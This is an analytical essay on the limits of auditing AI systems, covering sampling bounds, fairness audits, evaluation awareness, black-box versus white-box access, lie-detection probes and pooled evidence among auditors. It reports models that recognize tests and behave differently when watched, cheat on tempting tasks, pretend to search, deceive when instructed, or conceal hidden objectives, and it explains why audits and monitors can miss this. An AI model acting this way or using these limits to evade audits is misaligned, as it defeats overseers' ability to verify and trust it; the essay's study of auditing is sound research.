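Yan and Zhang left open what determines the number of queries an auditor needs when it doesn't know how the data are distributed. Ajarra and Basu (2026) answer this question in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. Their method learns how the model compares members of different groups, without reconstructing the whole model. The number of queries depends on how many of these comparisons can vary independently across the family of models. If a company can change one comparison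 without changing the others, the auditor has to check each one separately.

Most large models belong to very flexible families, which give the auditor little to exploit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, cite a proof that for sufficiently expressive models no way of choosing black-box queries beats random sampling. They then calculate how much a company can widen the disparity between groups after passing an audit. If N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the disparity, B the number of queries and s the size of the larger group, the company can always widen it by at least (N − B)/s.

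Suppose a company approves half the people in each of two groups of 1,000, so the disparity is zero. A random sample of 300 people would measure the disparity to within about 11 points. But even if the auditor chose the 300 queries that constrain the company most, the company could still create a disparity of 70 points afterwards. The auditor would have to query 950 people to limit it to 5 points. These figures assume that the company can fit any pattern of decisions. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary classifiers, the disparity grew by less than the bound.

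### Random spot checks

Random checks may also discourage false claims. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models this with two AI agents. A Trader proposes a transaction and attaches checkable claims about it, and a Risk Manager approves or rejects the proposal. The Risk Manager audits each proposal with probability q, and each audit checks B randomly chosen types of claim.

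Suppose there are 10 types of claim, one claim is false, and a check always exposes a false claim. With q = 0.5 and B = 3, the chance of detection is 0.5 × 3/10, or 15 percent. Over 10 proposals with one false claim each, the chance of at least one detection is 80 percent.

Whether this deters a false claim depends on the possible gain and loss. If a successful false claim gains V, a detected one loses L, and true and false claims take equal effort to write, then lying has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches V/(V + L). At a 15 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be at least 5.7 times the gain to deter lying.

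Bańka and Chudziak tested the scheme with GPT-4.1 in both roles and four types of claim. With an audit rate of q = 0.3, a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1, only 0.4 percent of approved proposals broke the limits. They attribute this to the threat of audits, but by their own formula deterrence would have required a detection rate of two thirds, and an audit rate of 0.3 caps detection at 30 percent. In their main experiment, the share of bad approvals also stayed below 1 percent without any audits. The Trader may have reported accurately regardless of the incentives, in which case the results don't show how a firm with a motive to lie would behave.

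Checking one claim was reported to be about as safe as checking all four. No audit failed when one claim was checked, but 26 percent failed when all four were. Checking one claim at random should have caught at least a quarter of those failures, unless they appeared only when two claims were compared. Either way, passing repeated spot checks was poor evidence that the claims were true.

### How much output a reviewer must check

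Auditors don't have to check at random if they have information about where the errors are. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output a person must review to keep the remaining errors below 1 percent. The tests covered six kinds of document work in financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms or reconciling a balance, with four models and three set-ups. The reviewer starts with the answers where the tool's stated confidence is lowest. Ahuja set the cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

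| Set-up | Share of output to review | Configurations in which errors stayed within 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The tool only does the task | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| It also cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| It then rechecks its own answers | 44% | 16 of 20 |

If a tool doesn't state its confidence, a reviewer has no basis for skipping any answers. Skipping answers above a confidence cut-off halves the work, but in 3 of 20 configurations it let too many errors through. The confidence scores were weak guides to correctness, ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A reviewer could guard against missed errors by checking a random sample of the answers that the cut-off would skip. Finding no errors in 300 of them would rule out an error rate of 1 percent there too.

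Ahuja also describes an error in one of the study's own answer keys, which marked two models wrong for correct answers. Every automatic check passed, and Ahuja found the error only because a result looked implausible. Errors of judgment also affect the sampling bound, which assumes that the auditor judges each item correctly. If an auditor misses one in five unapproved emails, a sample of 300 emails that all appear clean rules out only rates above about 1.25 percent, instead of rates above 1 percent.

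### Random draws from a stable system

A firm that picks the 300 emails itself can pick clean ones, so the auditor must draw them, using a complete list such as the gateway's log. If one grant covers a batch of 100 emails, an auditor might save time by drawing three batches and reading all 300 emails in them. But this amounts to only three draws, because either all the emails in a batch have a grant or none do. If 1 percent of batches lack a grant, the auditor will draw none of those batches 97 percent of the time.

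A random sample from this quarter's log can't include next quarter's emails, so sampling, like inspection, cannot verify the claim about all future emails. A bound from the sample applies to later emails only if the agent, its users and the software around it stay much the same.

OpenAI has tested how well such estimates hold after a model's release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared these forecasts with the real rates. Across 60 comparisons, the two correlated closely (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But they underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, forecasting 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations when the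 true figure was 35.2.

A larger sample would not have fixed that error. Williams and colleagues trace most of it to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between models, although changes to the models' instructions during deployment make this comparison uncertain.

A sample of checks can easily miss rare failures, even when nothing changes over time. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. The chance of missing it is about 90 percent.

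### Models that recognize a test

An auditor who sends test prompts to a model samples its behaviour under test. The results apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Williams and colleagues found a wider gap between tests and real conversations for GPT-5.2, which labelled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. Their simulated deployments were much harder to recognise as tests.

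Auditors can't rely on a model to mention when it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The rate at which the model identified tests when asked rose from 12.5 percent in the earlier version to 45.5 percent in the later one, while the rate at which it raised the subject unasked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Auditors with access to a model's internals can also examine its activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of six open-weight models could separate test prompts from real ones.

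A model may recognize a test without changing what it does, and the evidence on this is mixed. The most direct comparison comes from a forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). In a task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. This fell to 7 percent when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The post covers a few days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

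An OpenAI study from November 2026 found a difference in the opposite direction, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models respected the warnings in 61 percent of runs where they correctly guessed what the test measured, but in 23 percent of runs where they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly.

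An auditor therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave better when watched. Extra test prompts don't help either. If Fable 5.2 cheats in 7 percent of labelled tests and 34 percent of unlabelled ones, running a million labelled tests will only make the 7 percent estimate more precise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

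The problem is smaller where tests resemble real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if the task itself makes a model suspicious, and the same task occurs in deployment, the model will be suspicious there too, so the test still represents its real behaviour. The auditor of the email agent can avoid the problem entirely by sampling the gateway's log, because the agent sent those emails in the course of its work. This works only for past conduct that left a record, so a regulator who wants to know before release whether a model would help with an attack cannot use it.

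### The lottery objection

Even a perfect sample gives only a high probability, and the philosopher Henry Kyburg published an argument in 1961 that high probability is not knowledge. In a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.99 percent chance of losing. If that were enough for knowledge, someone could know of each ticket that it had lost, and could combine these conclusions to know that no ticket had won, which is false.

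The email agent can produce the same situation. Suppose each grant covers exactly one email, and the server's counter shows 9,999 grants for 10,000 emails. Each email has a 99.99 percent chance of having a grant, but the auditor can't claim to know of each email that it has one, because together those claims would contradict the counter. Either knowledge requires more than high probability, or people can know each of two things without knowing both. Under the strict definition, knowledge requires more than high probability, so before reading email 7, the auditor doesn't know that it was approved.

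Defenders of sampling can accept all this and reply that decisions don't require knowledge, only a judgment of how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Suppose checking an email costs $2 and finding an unapproved one in time saves $100. At a violation rate below 1 percent, each further check saves less than $1 on average, so the auditor should stop after 300 clean emails. If finding one saves $1 million, a violation rate of one in 10,000 justifies reading every email, and 300 clean emails are far too few to rule out that rate.

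I think this reasoning works for decisions about a whole record, but it doesn't justify accusations about one email. If 99 percent of a batch lacked approval, an auditor could fairly report that rate, but it would be wrong to discipline the sender of a particular email without checking that email.

The reply also depends on calibrated risks, meaning that about 95 percent of the conclusions an auditor holds with 95 percent probability are true. The sampling bound doesn't ensure this by itself. Imagine 100 firms, of which 10 have perfect records and 90 have a violation rate of 1 percent. The auditor draws 300 emails from each. All 10 perfect firms produce clean samples, and so do about 4 of the others. If the auditor reports that every firm with a clean sample has a rate below 1 percent, about 30 percent of those reports are wrong, although each used a 95 percent confidence level. To turn the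 bound into a probability, a regulator needs to know how common violations are among the firms it audits. It could find out by having auditors read the full records of a few firms chosen at random.

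## Whether more checking can make up for less access

An auditor needs both time and the company's permission to read its full records. Companies often refuse permission because internal access can expose trade secrets and personal data. The auditor may then get extra queries to the model instead, or use more computation to analyze the answers. Researchers disagree about how far this extra checking can make up for the missing access.

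*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor's access limits what an audit can establish. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and can't guarantee anything about the system from a finite number of queries without further assumptions. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and activations and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

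Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a narrower argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that testing a model's behaviour is enough to put a bound on bias or to show that a capability is present, but deny that it can verify the absence of something, such as deception or a hidden objective (a goal the model pursues without revealing it). A model that conceals such a goal during tests produces the same test record as a model without one.

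Others hold that the access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, which shows how the whole car performs without inspecting every part. They consider black-box access "more than enough" in many cases, and more informative than the training data or the training procedure alone, since the same data or the same procedure can produce very different models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the necessary minimum and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Goyal and colleagues argue that access, data and computation can partly replace one another, at rates that researchers can measure.

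Developers still have reason to worry about leaks if they offer auditors more queries instead of wider access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary query access to extract training data and imitate models, and Cen and colleagues suggest capping queries for a similar reason. Wider access also doesn't require handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe auditors who run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the model, or who work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do.

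### Two systems with the same record

The argument for a limit is short. Suppose the firm complied in one possible state, c, and broke its rule in another, h. Suppose also that, at a fixed access level, every available check gives the same result in both states.

1. The auditor's first check gives the same result in c and in h.
2. The auditor chooses the second check in light of the first result. That result was the same, so the auditor makes the same choice in both states and again gets the same result.
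3. The same holds for every later check. If c or h is the actual state, the evidence E still contains both after n checks, however large n is.

The compliance claim is true in c and false in h, so an auditor in either state never knows whether it is true. In the logic of effort, every body of evidence that contains one of the two states also contains the other, so the claim is neither verifiable nor refutable.

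The argument also covers systems whose answers are partly random. If any series of checks is equally likely to produce a given record whether or not the system is compliant, a procedure that passes the compliant system 95 percent of the time also passes the non-compliant one 95 percent of the time. A larger sample would not help the auditor tell the two apart.

An auditor who sees only the text of the agent's emails cannot tell, even after reading all 10,000, whether a person approved all of them or none, because the text would be the same either way. If nobody approved any, a single lookup in the grant log is enough to show it.

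The weights of the agent's model would not help here, because they contain no record of who approved email 7. Yet they reveal far more about the agent than its emails do, and a developer would guard them more closely than the log. So the argument doesn't show that the next level of access will separate c from h, nor does it require access levels to form a single order from less to more.

The argument also doesn't show that such pairs are common, because it starts by supposing that one exists. For some claims, no such pair can exist. One example is a rule that concerns only a system's outputs, checked by an auditor who can send any input and get the system's real answers. Two systems that respond identically to every input either both keep the rule or both break it. The auditor's difficulty is then the number of possible inputs (there are 10^250 possible prompts of 50 tokens) rather than the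 level of access.

A true pair can therefore arise only in two ways. First, the claim may concern something other than outputs, such as a person's approval or the content of the training data. For example, Casper and colleagues point out that abilities a developer has trained a model to suppress can return after a little further training. Two models could answer every query alike and still differ in how easily someone could restore such an ability. Second, the answers that reach the auditor may differ from the system's behaviour in real use, because the model recognizes the test or the developer alters the answers.

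Seth and Sankarapu's concealing model belongs to the second group, although it and a harmless model don't strictly form a pair. If the concealing model pursues its goal in real use, something about real use must trigger that behavior, and an auditor who reproduced those conditions would see the difference. Its test record matches a harmless model's only because the auditor hasn't found the right inputs.

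### When the two systems differ slightly

Whether an auditor can find the right inputs is a question about effort. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models that behave safely except on certain inputs, which are rare in tests and common in use. Let τ be the largest difference between a safe and an unsafe model in the probability of any outcome of a single test query. After m independent queries, the largest difference in the probability of any outcome is at most

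1 − (1 − τ)^m.

If τ is 0, this bound is 0 for every m, and no amount of testing helps. If τ is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries that passes the safe model 95 percent of the time also passes the unsafe one at least 94.9 percent of the time. With 3 million queries, the bound rises to 95 percent and no longer rules out a good test. For any τ above 0, enough queries will raise the bound this far, though perhaps more queries than anyone can run.

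Adapting queries to earlier answers doesn't always reduce the number an auditor needs. Srivastava proves that if the unsafe inputs make up a fraction ε of all inputs and are scattered unpredictably, even an adaptive auditor has at most an mε chance of hitting one in m queries. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are also models whose unsafe behaviour an auditor with realistic computing power can't find without a secret that someone else holds.

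These are worst cases that ordinary training may not produce. In one of Srivastava's more everyday examples, a developer tests a self-driving car mostly on dry roads, but a customer drives it only in snow. An auditor who suspects the problem can test the car in snow without looking inside its software.

Srivastava assumes that an auditor with access to a model's internals also has a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal values and predicts whether the unsafe behaviour is active. The number of samples the proof requires is proportional to 1/q², where q is the probe's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe of quality 0.1 therefore requires 100 times as many samples as a perfect one, and a probe of quality 0 is useless. Srivastava's white-box auditor is also allowed to draw inputs from real use, while the black-box auditors are not, so part of the white-box advantage could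 come from better data.

Casper and colleagues themselves give evidence that queries can replace access, though less efficiently. They write that many black-box methods for finding inputs that make a model fail are inefficient versions of white-box ones. The black-box methods use many queries to estimate how the output responds to small changes in the input, which an auditor with the weights can calculate directly. This inefficiency is a good reason to give auditors the weights, but it doesn't show that auditors without them can't find the same failures.

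### A model that may change after the audit

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company that may change its model after the audit, provided the new model repeats every answer the auditor already has, as Yan and Zhang also assumed. They prove that if the company's family of models can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing the queries restricts later changes more than random sampling does, because the answer to one question carries no information about the others. A similar result holds if the family can fit every pattern with a limited rate of error.

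Godinot and colleagues also ran experiments on common models for tabular data. The more flexible the model family, the less an audit restricted what the company could do afterwards. Their proofs and experiments cover yes-or-no models and rules about the difference between two groups.

Despite the theorem, an auditor can still use a random sample to measure such a model's disparity on the day of the audit. But when the aim is to limit later changes, a cleverer way of choosing the sample can't substitute for a larger one.

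Godinot and colleagues hope their work will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access. But access to the weights would not be enough by itself, because a company that can replace its model after a series of queries can also replace it after an auditor has studied the weights. The auditor also needs evidence that the model in use is still the one under audit. A published commitment to the weights, with proofs that the served answers came from them, would provide that evidence. Ordinary sampling would then work again, even if the auditor never saw the weights.

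### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues measured how well access, data and computation can substitute for one another. The auditor in each experiment is a probe, here a small neural network that produces a finding from whatever it is allowed to see. They trained a probe for every combination of access level, number of queries and probe size, and scored it on cases not used in training. If a probe with many queries and little access scores as well as one with few queries and more access, an auditor can trade one for the other.

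| | Fairness gap | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | How much the average prediction differs between two groups | Whether the reported answer is the one the model really gave to this query | Whether a reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
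| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates two classes. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

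For the fairness gap, data and computation mattered most. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This fits the indistinguishability argument, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs and can be calculated from those outputs alone.

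Detecting altered answers gave the opposite result. With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed near 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Averaged over all budgets, adding access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, while the middle layer made almost no difference. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly at the higher access levels.

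More effort can't raise the result above 0.50 for an auditor whose probe judges each answer separately and has never seen the model under test. Extra queries give the probe more training examples but don't let it compare one model's answers with each other. An auditor who asked a single model thousands of questions might learn how it usually answers well enough to notice an answer that didn't fit. Goyal and colleagues accept that a probe given only predictions would have to learn the model itself.

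The access needed also depended on how carefully the developer chose the false answers. In a version of the test where the developer chose them more crudely, the raw score was enough for almost perfect detection.

### Lie detection with and without hidden layers

For lies, Goyal and colleagues used an existing set of transcripts in which a user asks a language model whether a statement is true. Hidden instructions tell the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instructions.

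Averaged over the four models, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave an AUROC of 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. On average, then, thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With one layer, 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98. The results for individual models, with the largest probe, are less uniform.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
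|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

For Mistral, more data made up for the missing layer. For Gemma, the data and the layer helped equally, and for Qwen, the layer helped far more. Goyal and colleagues warn that a regulator who sets an access requirement by studying one model may set it wrongly for another.

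Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. So if a developer refuses full access but agrees to reveal that one layer, the audit might lose little, at least for lies of this kind. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. But even the largest probe had only 30,000 parameters, so we can learn little from the experiment about what heavy computation could achieve.

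These scores all come from the kind of lie on which the probes trained. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on three other kinds:

- A user states a harmful purpose, and the model denies knowing an answer that it knows.
- Under the same pressure, the model picks a different answer from the one it normally gives.
- The model describes itself as the opposite of what it usually claims to be.

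With all the data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.67 on the new ones. When models picked a different answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47. More training data slightly lowered the average score on new lies for every probe that used hidden layers, but raised it for probes that did not. More access also lowered the score for some kinds of lie.

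In the formal model, extra access can't make two states harder to tell apart, because the auditor can ignore it. But a trained probe has no means of identifying which information to ignore. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to detect traces of the instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for another reason. A firm's claim that its model doesn't deceive users covers every kind of deception, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure for that claim.

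Goyal and colleagues describe several limits of their study. The auditors are simulated, and building them required every level of access as well as the true answer in each case, which no real auditor has. Only the third task uses large language models, and it relies on benchmark transcripts instead of a realistic deployment. Each score is a lower bound, since another method might do better with the same resources. In their results, for example, the probes read a compressed version of each hidden layer, and the best probe with one layer scored 0.964 on Mistral, while a simple statistical model that read the same layer uncompressed scored 0.994.

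A lower bound helps one side of the dispute more than the other, because a high score proves that a set of resources was enough for the task, but a low score doesn't prove that it wasn't.

### Looking for a hidden objective

The best-known direct comparison of auditors with different access is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025, in which teams examined a language model without being told its hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

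The game shows that wider access can determine whether an auditor succeeds with the effort available, but it doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. Seth and Sankarapu describe the same game as a success for teams with tools for interpreting a model's internals over a team without access to the data. One failure doesn't show that queries would never have worked. Because the model did have the objective, the game tested whether teams could find one, not whether they could establish that a model has none.

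For absence claims, Seth and Sankarapu point to probes that separated honest from strategically deceptive replies with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest ones. If a model deceived in 100 of every 100,000 replies, such a probe would flag 95 to 99 of those and 999 honest replies, so only about 9 percent of its flags would be correct. It would still narrow the search to about 1,100 replies, but an auditor couldn't conclude from a flag alone that a reply was deceptive.

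Regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept probabilities instead of proof, so one could object that AI regulators can do the same. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions of use. Nobody has a comparable description of how an advanced AI model can fail. This answer is persuasive for hidden objectives but much less so for a narrow rule about outputs, where the auditor can describe a failure exactly, and Seth and Sankarapu make the same distinction.

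They also concede that methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to verify absence claims. They consider it the strongest objection to their proposal that a regulator might replace weak behavioural evidence with equally weak internal evidence that merely looks more scientific. They therefore want three kinds of evidence to agree:

- a probe that predicts when the behaviour in question will occur;
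- an experiment that disables the parts of the model thought to produce it;
- a comparison of the model before and after its safety training.

In their proposed trial, the probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on scenarios it was not trained on. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of scenarios matters more than the threshold. A probe could pass easily if the test scenarios resembled the training scenarios, but fail if they involved a different kind of deception.

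Access to a model's internals doesn't remove the problem of proving that something is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal values whether the user is conservative or liberal, this is stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of unbiased replies. But the auditor can try only some of the possible classifiers, just as they can try only some of the possible prompts, and a better classifier might succeed.

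### Settling the question for one claim

Whether more checking can make up for less access depends on the claim, so an auditor can ask what would settle each one. The answer differs across four claims about the email agent.

| Claim | Can more queries to the agent replace other access? | What would settle the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent offers help to two groups of customers at rates within 5 points of each other | Yes, provided the agent in use is the one tested | Several thousand random queries for each group, more if the rates differ by almost 5 points |
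| A person approved each of the quarter's 10,000 emails | No, because the agent's answers are the same either way | The delivery log and the grant log |
| The developer did not train the agent on customers' private emails | Only to refute the claim, if the agent reproduces such an email | Complete training records |
| The agent has no hidden objective | Disputed | No accepted method yet |

For the last kind of claim, researchers could extend the auditing game. The organizers would train some models with a hidden objective and others without one, then give them to teams with different levels of access and different budgets. If the teams with only queries reached the required accuracy as their budgets grew, more checking would have made up for less access for that claim. If their accuracy levelled off below the requirement, this would be evidence of a limit, though a better method might still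 overcome it. A proof that two models, one with the objective and one without, give the same result on every available check would show that no amount of such checking could tell that pair apart.

The trial needs models without a hidden objective, because otherwise a team that always reports one would score perfectly. Some teams should have the weights but not the training data, and others the reverse. The trial should also include kinds of hidden objectives that no team has trained its tools on.

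Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their view if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone. They would also change it if trials showed that internal evidence distinguished safe models from deceptive ones no better than well-designed behavioural tests. Both conditions can be tested, but a trial can include only objectives that its organizers know how to plant. An objective that arose by accident in ordinary training might look different from all of them, both in the model's answers and in its internal values.

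## What parties with different access know, separately and together

An auditor who cannot get wider access can sometimes ask people who already have it. At the firm with the email agent, the operator of the mail gateway can read the delivery log, and the operator of the authorization server can read the grant log. The two logs together may show whether the firm broke its rule even when neither log does so alone.

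To extend the model to several parties, let E_i be the evidence of party i, the set of states that its own observations leave open. There are then three kinds of knowledge to distinguish:

- Party i has individual knowledge of a claim C when E_i ⊆ C, as before.
- A group has distributed knowledge of C when the intersection of its members' evidence lies inside C.
- A group has common knowledge of C when every member knows C, every member knows that every member knows C, and so on without end.

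A group can have distributed knowledge of something that none of its members knows. Common knowledge requires much more than individual knowledge, because each member must also know what the others know.

### One violation, two logs

Take the email that the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. Before anyone reads a log, there are four possible states:

- DG: the agent sent the email, and a grant covers it.
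- DN: the agent sent the email without a grant.
- UG: a grant exists, but the agent never sent the email.
- UN: the agent never sent the email, and no grant exists.

The firm broke its rule only in DN, the actual state. The gateway operator sees the delivery, so the operator's evidence is {DG, DN}. The server's keeper finds no grant for this recipient and document, so the keeper's evidence is {DN, UN}. Neither knows of the violation, since each one's evidence includes a state in which the firm complied. The intersection of their evidence is {DN}, so they have distributed knowledge of the violation.

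One party alone can be enough to clear the firm. If a grant existed, whoever keeps the server would know, without asking anyone, that the email broke no rule.

Combining the evidence works only if the grant log is complete and someone has a record that the agent sent the email. In another of Zhao's episodes, the gateway log has four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. People may also have used that account, so the two logs together don't establish who sent the fourth email.

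A regulator who asks for conclusions instead of logs would miss the violation of 6 March. If the regulator asked the operator and the keeper whether they know of a violation, both would truthfully answer no. They would give the same answers in all four states, so the regulator would learn nothing from them.

What the two parties know also depends on how they share their logs. If the operator forwards the delivery log, the keeper learns of the violation, but the operator doesn't, and may not know whether the keeper has read the log. If they compare the logs at a meeting, the violation becomes common knowledge between them. This could matter if each would suspend the agent only when sure that the other will support the decision.

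### Whom one must be, and whom one must ask

*Knowledge on a Budget* allows the resource needed to obtain evidence to be a permission or a group of people instead of an amount of money or time. Reaching a conclusion then requires having a particular permission or asking particular people.

Majer and colleagues model permissions using the roles that a company assigns to its database users. A resource is a qualification, which is a list of roles. A user meets it by holding any role on the list, so a longer list is a weaker requirement. A qualification is enough for a conclusion if every role on the list gives access to data that establish the conclusion. To meet two qualifications together, a user must hold a role that appears on both lists.

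Majer and colleagues, by contrast, treat the group as the resource. They imagine an outside observer who can question any finite group and receive its distributed knowledge. Combining two groups means questioning the members of both. Suppose the firm also has an internal auditor who may read both logs.

| Conclusion | Roles that can reach it alone | Smallest group to ask without the internal auditor |
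|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the email | Gateway operator, internal auditor | Gateway operator |
| No grant covers the email | Server's keeper, internal auditor | Server's keeper |
| The firm broke its rule | Internal auditor | Gateway operator and server's keeper |

Without an internal auditor, the two lists share no role, so nobody at the firm can reach the third conclusion alone. Majer and colleagues note that such restrictions can keep sensitive facts from particular users, so the firm may have arranged this deliberately. An outside auditor can still reach the conclusion by asking both people.

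Whom the auditor needs to ask may depend on what happened. The auditor needs both people to establish the violation, but would have needed only the server's keeper if a grant existed. This makes it hard to choose in practice, because the auditor has to decide whom to ask before knowing what happened. The formal definition of cost does not identify the smallest sufficient group. Majer and colleagues point out that when the definition is applied to groups, the cost of every conclusion is the set of all agents, so the auditor has to search for the smallest group separately.

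Objecting to a finding can also require knowledge from more than one party. A finding might withstand everything the firm's IT staff could produce against it, but fail once the firm can also consult the outside company that hosts its servers.

### When pooling evidence destroys knowledge

Under the strict definition, no member loses knowledge when a group pools its evidence, because pooling only removes states. (Claims about someone's ignorance are again an exception.)

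The result changes if evidence can be false. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) extends topological evidence logic to groups. Each member has hard evidence, which is always true, and soft evidence, which may be false. The group's hard evidence is the intersection of its members' hard evidence. Its soft evidence includes every member's pieces and every consistent combination of them. The group knows a claim if its pooled evidence contains a true argument for it that no other pooled evidence contradicts.

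Their example is a murder trial in which both members of a group know that the accused is guilty, but would lose that knowledge if they shared their evidence. The accused, Charles, killed his wife, Daisy, and intended to. The example treats the killing and the intent as separate crimes, so either is enough for guilt. Alice, the jury's foreperson, and Bob, the detective, each have one true and one false piece of evidence, and neither has access to the other's.

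| | True evidence | False evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Charles asked about collecting life insurance days before the death, which shows intent | A friend lies under oath that Charles was at home with him |
| Bob | A drunk witness saw Charles kill Daisy | Charles fabricated love letters that suggest he had no intent |

Alice's two pieces of evidence are consistent and suggest that Charles planned a murder but did not carry it out, which still makes him guilty. She knows that he is guilty, because the evidence of intent is true and nothing else she has contradicts it. Bob's evidence suggests that Charles killed Daisy without intending to. Bob also knows that Charles is guilty, because the witness is right and nothing Bob has contradicts the witness.

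When Alice and Bob share everything, they can combine the false alibi with the fabricated letters. If Charles was at home and had no intent, he is innocent. This combination contradicts every argument for his guilt, so they no longer know or even believe that he is guilty.

An audit team could lose a finding in the same way. Suppose an email breaks the rule if it lacks a grant or goes to a barred recipient, and the press email broke it in both ways. One auditor has the true grant log and a false list of barred recipients that omits the press address. The other has the true list and a forged grant. Each knows that the email broke the rule. When they pool their evidence, the false list and the forged grant together form a consistent case that the firm complied, which the auditors can't yet rule out.

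Such a loss requires false evidence from someone in the group. If every piece in the pool is true, every combination of pieces contains the actual state, so no combination can contradict a true argument. Baltag and colleagues prove that a group never comes to believe a claim is false if one member knew it was true. Sharing evidence can therefore leave the team unsure about a violation that one member knew about, but it can't convince the team that the violation didn't happen. They also prove that if one member knows a claim and the group would still believe it after sharing evidence, the group knows it.

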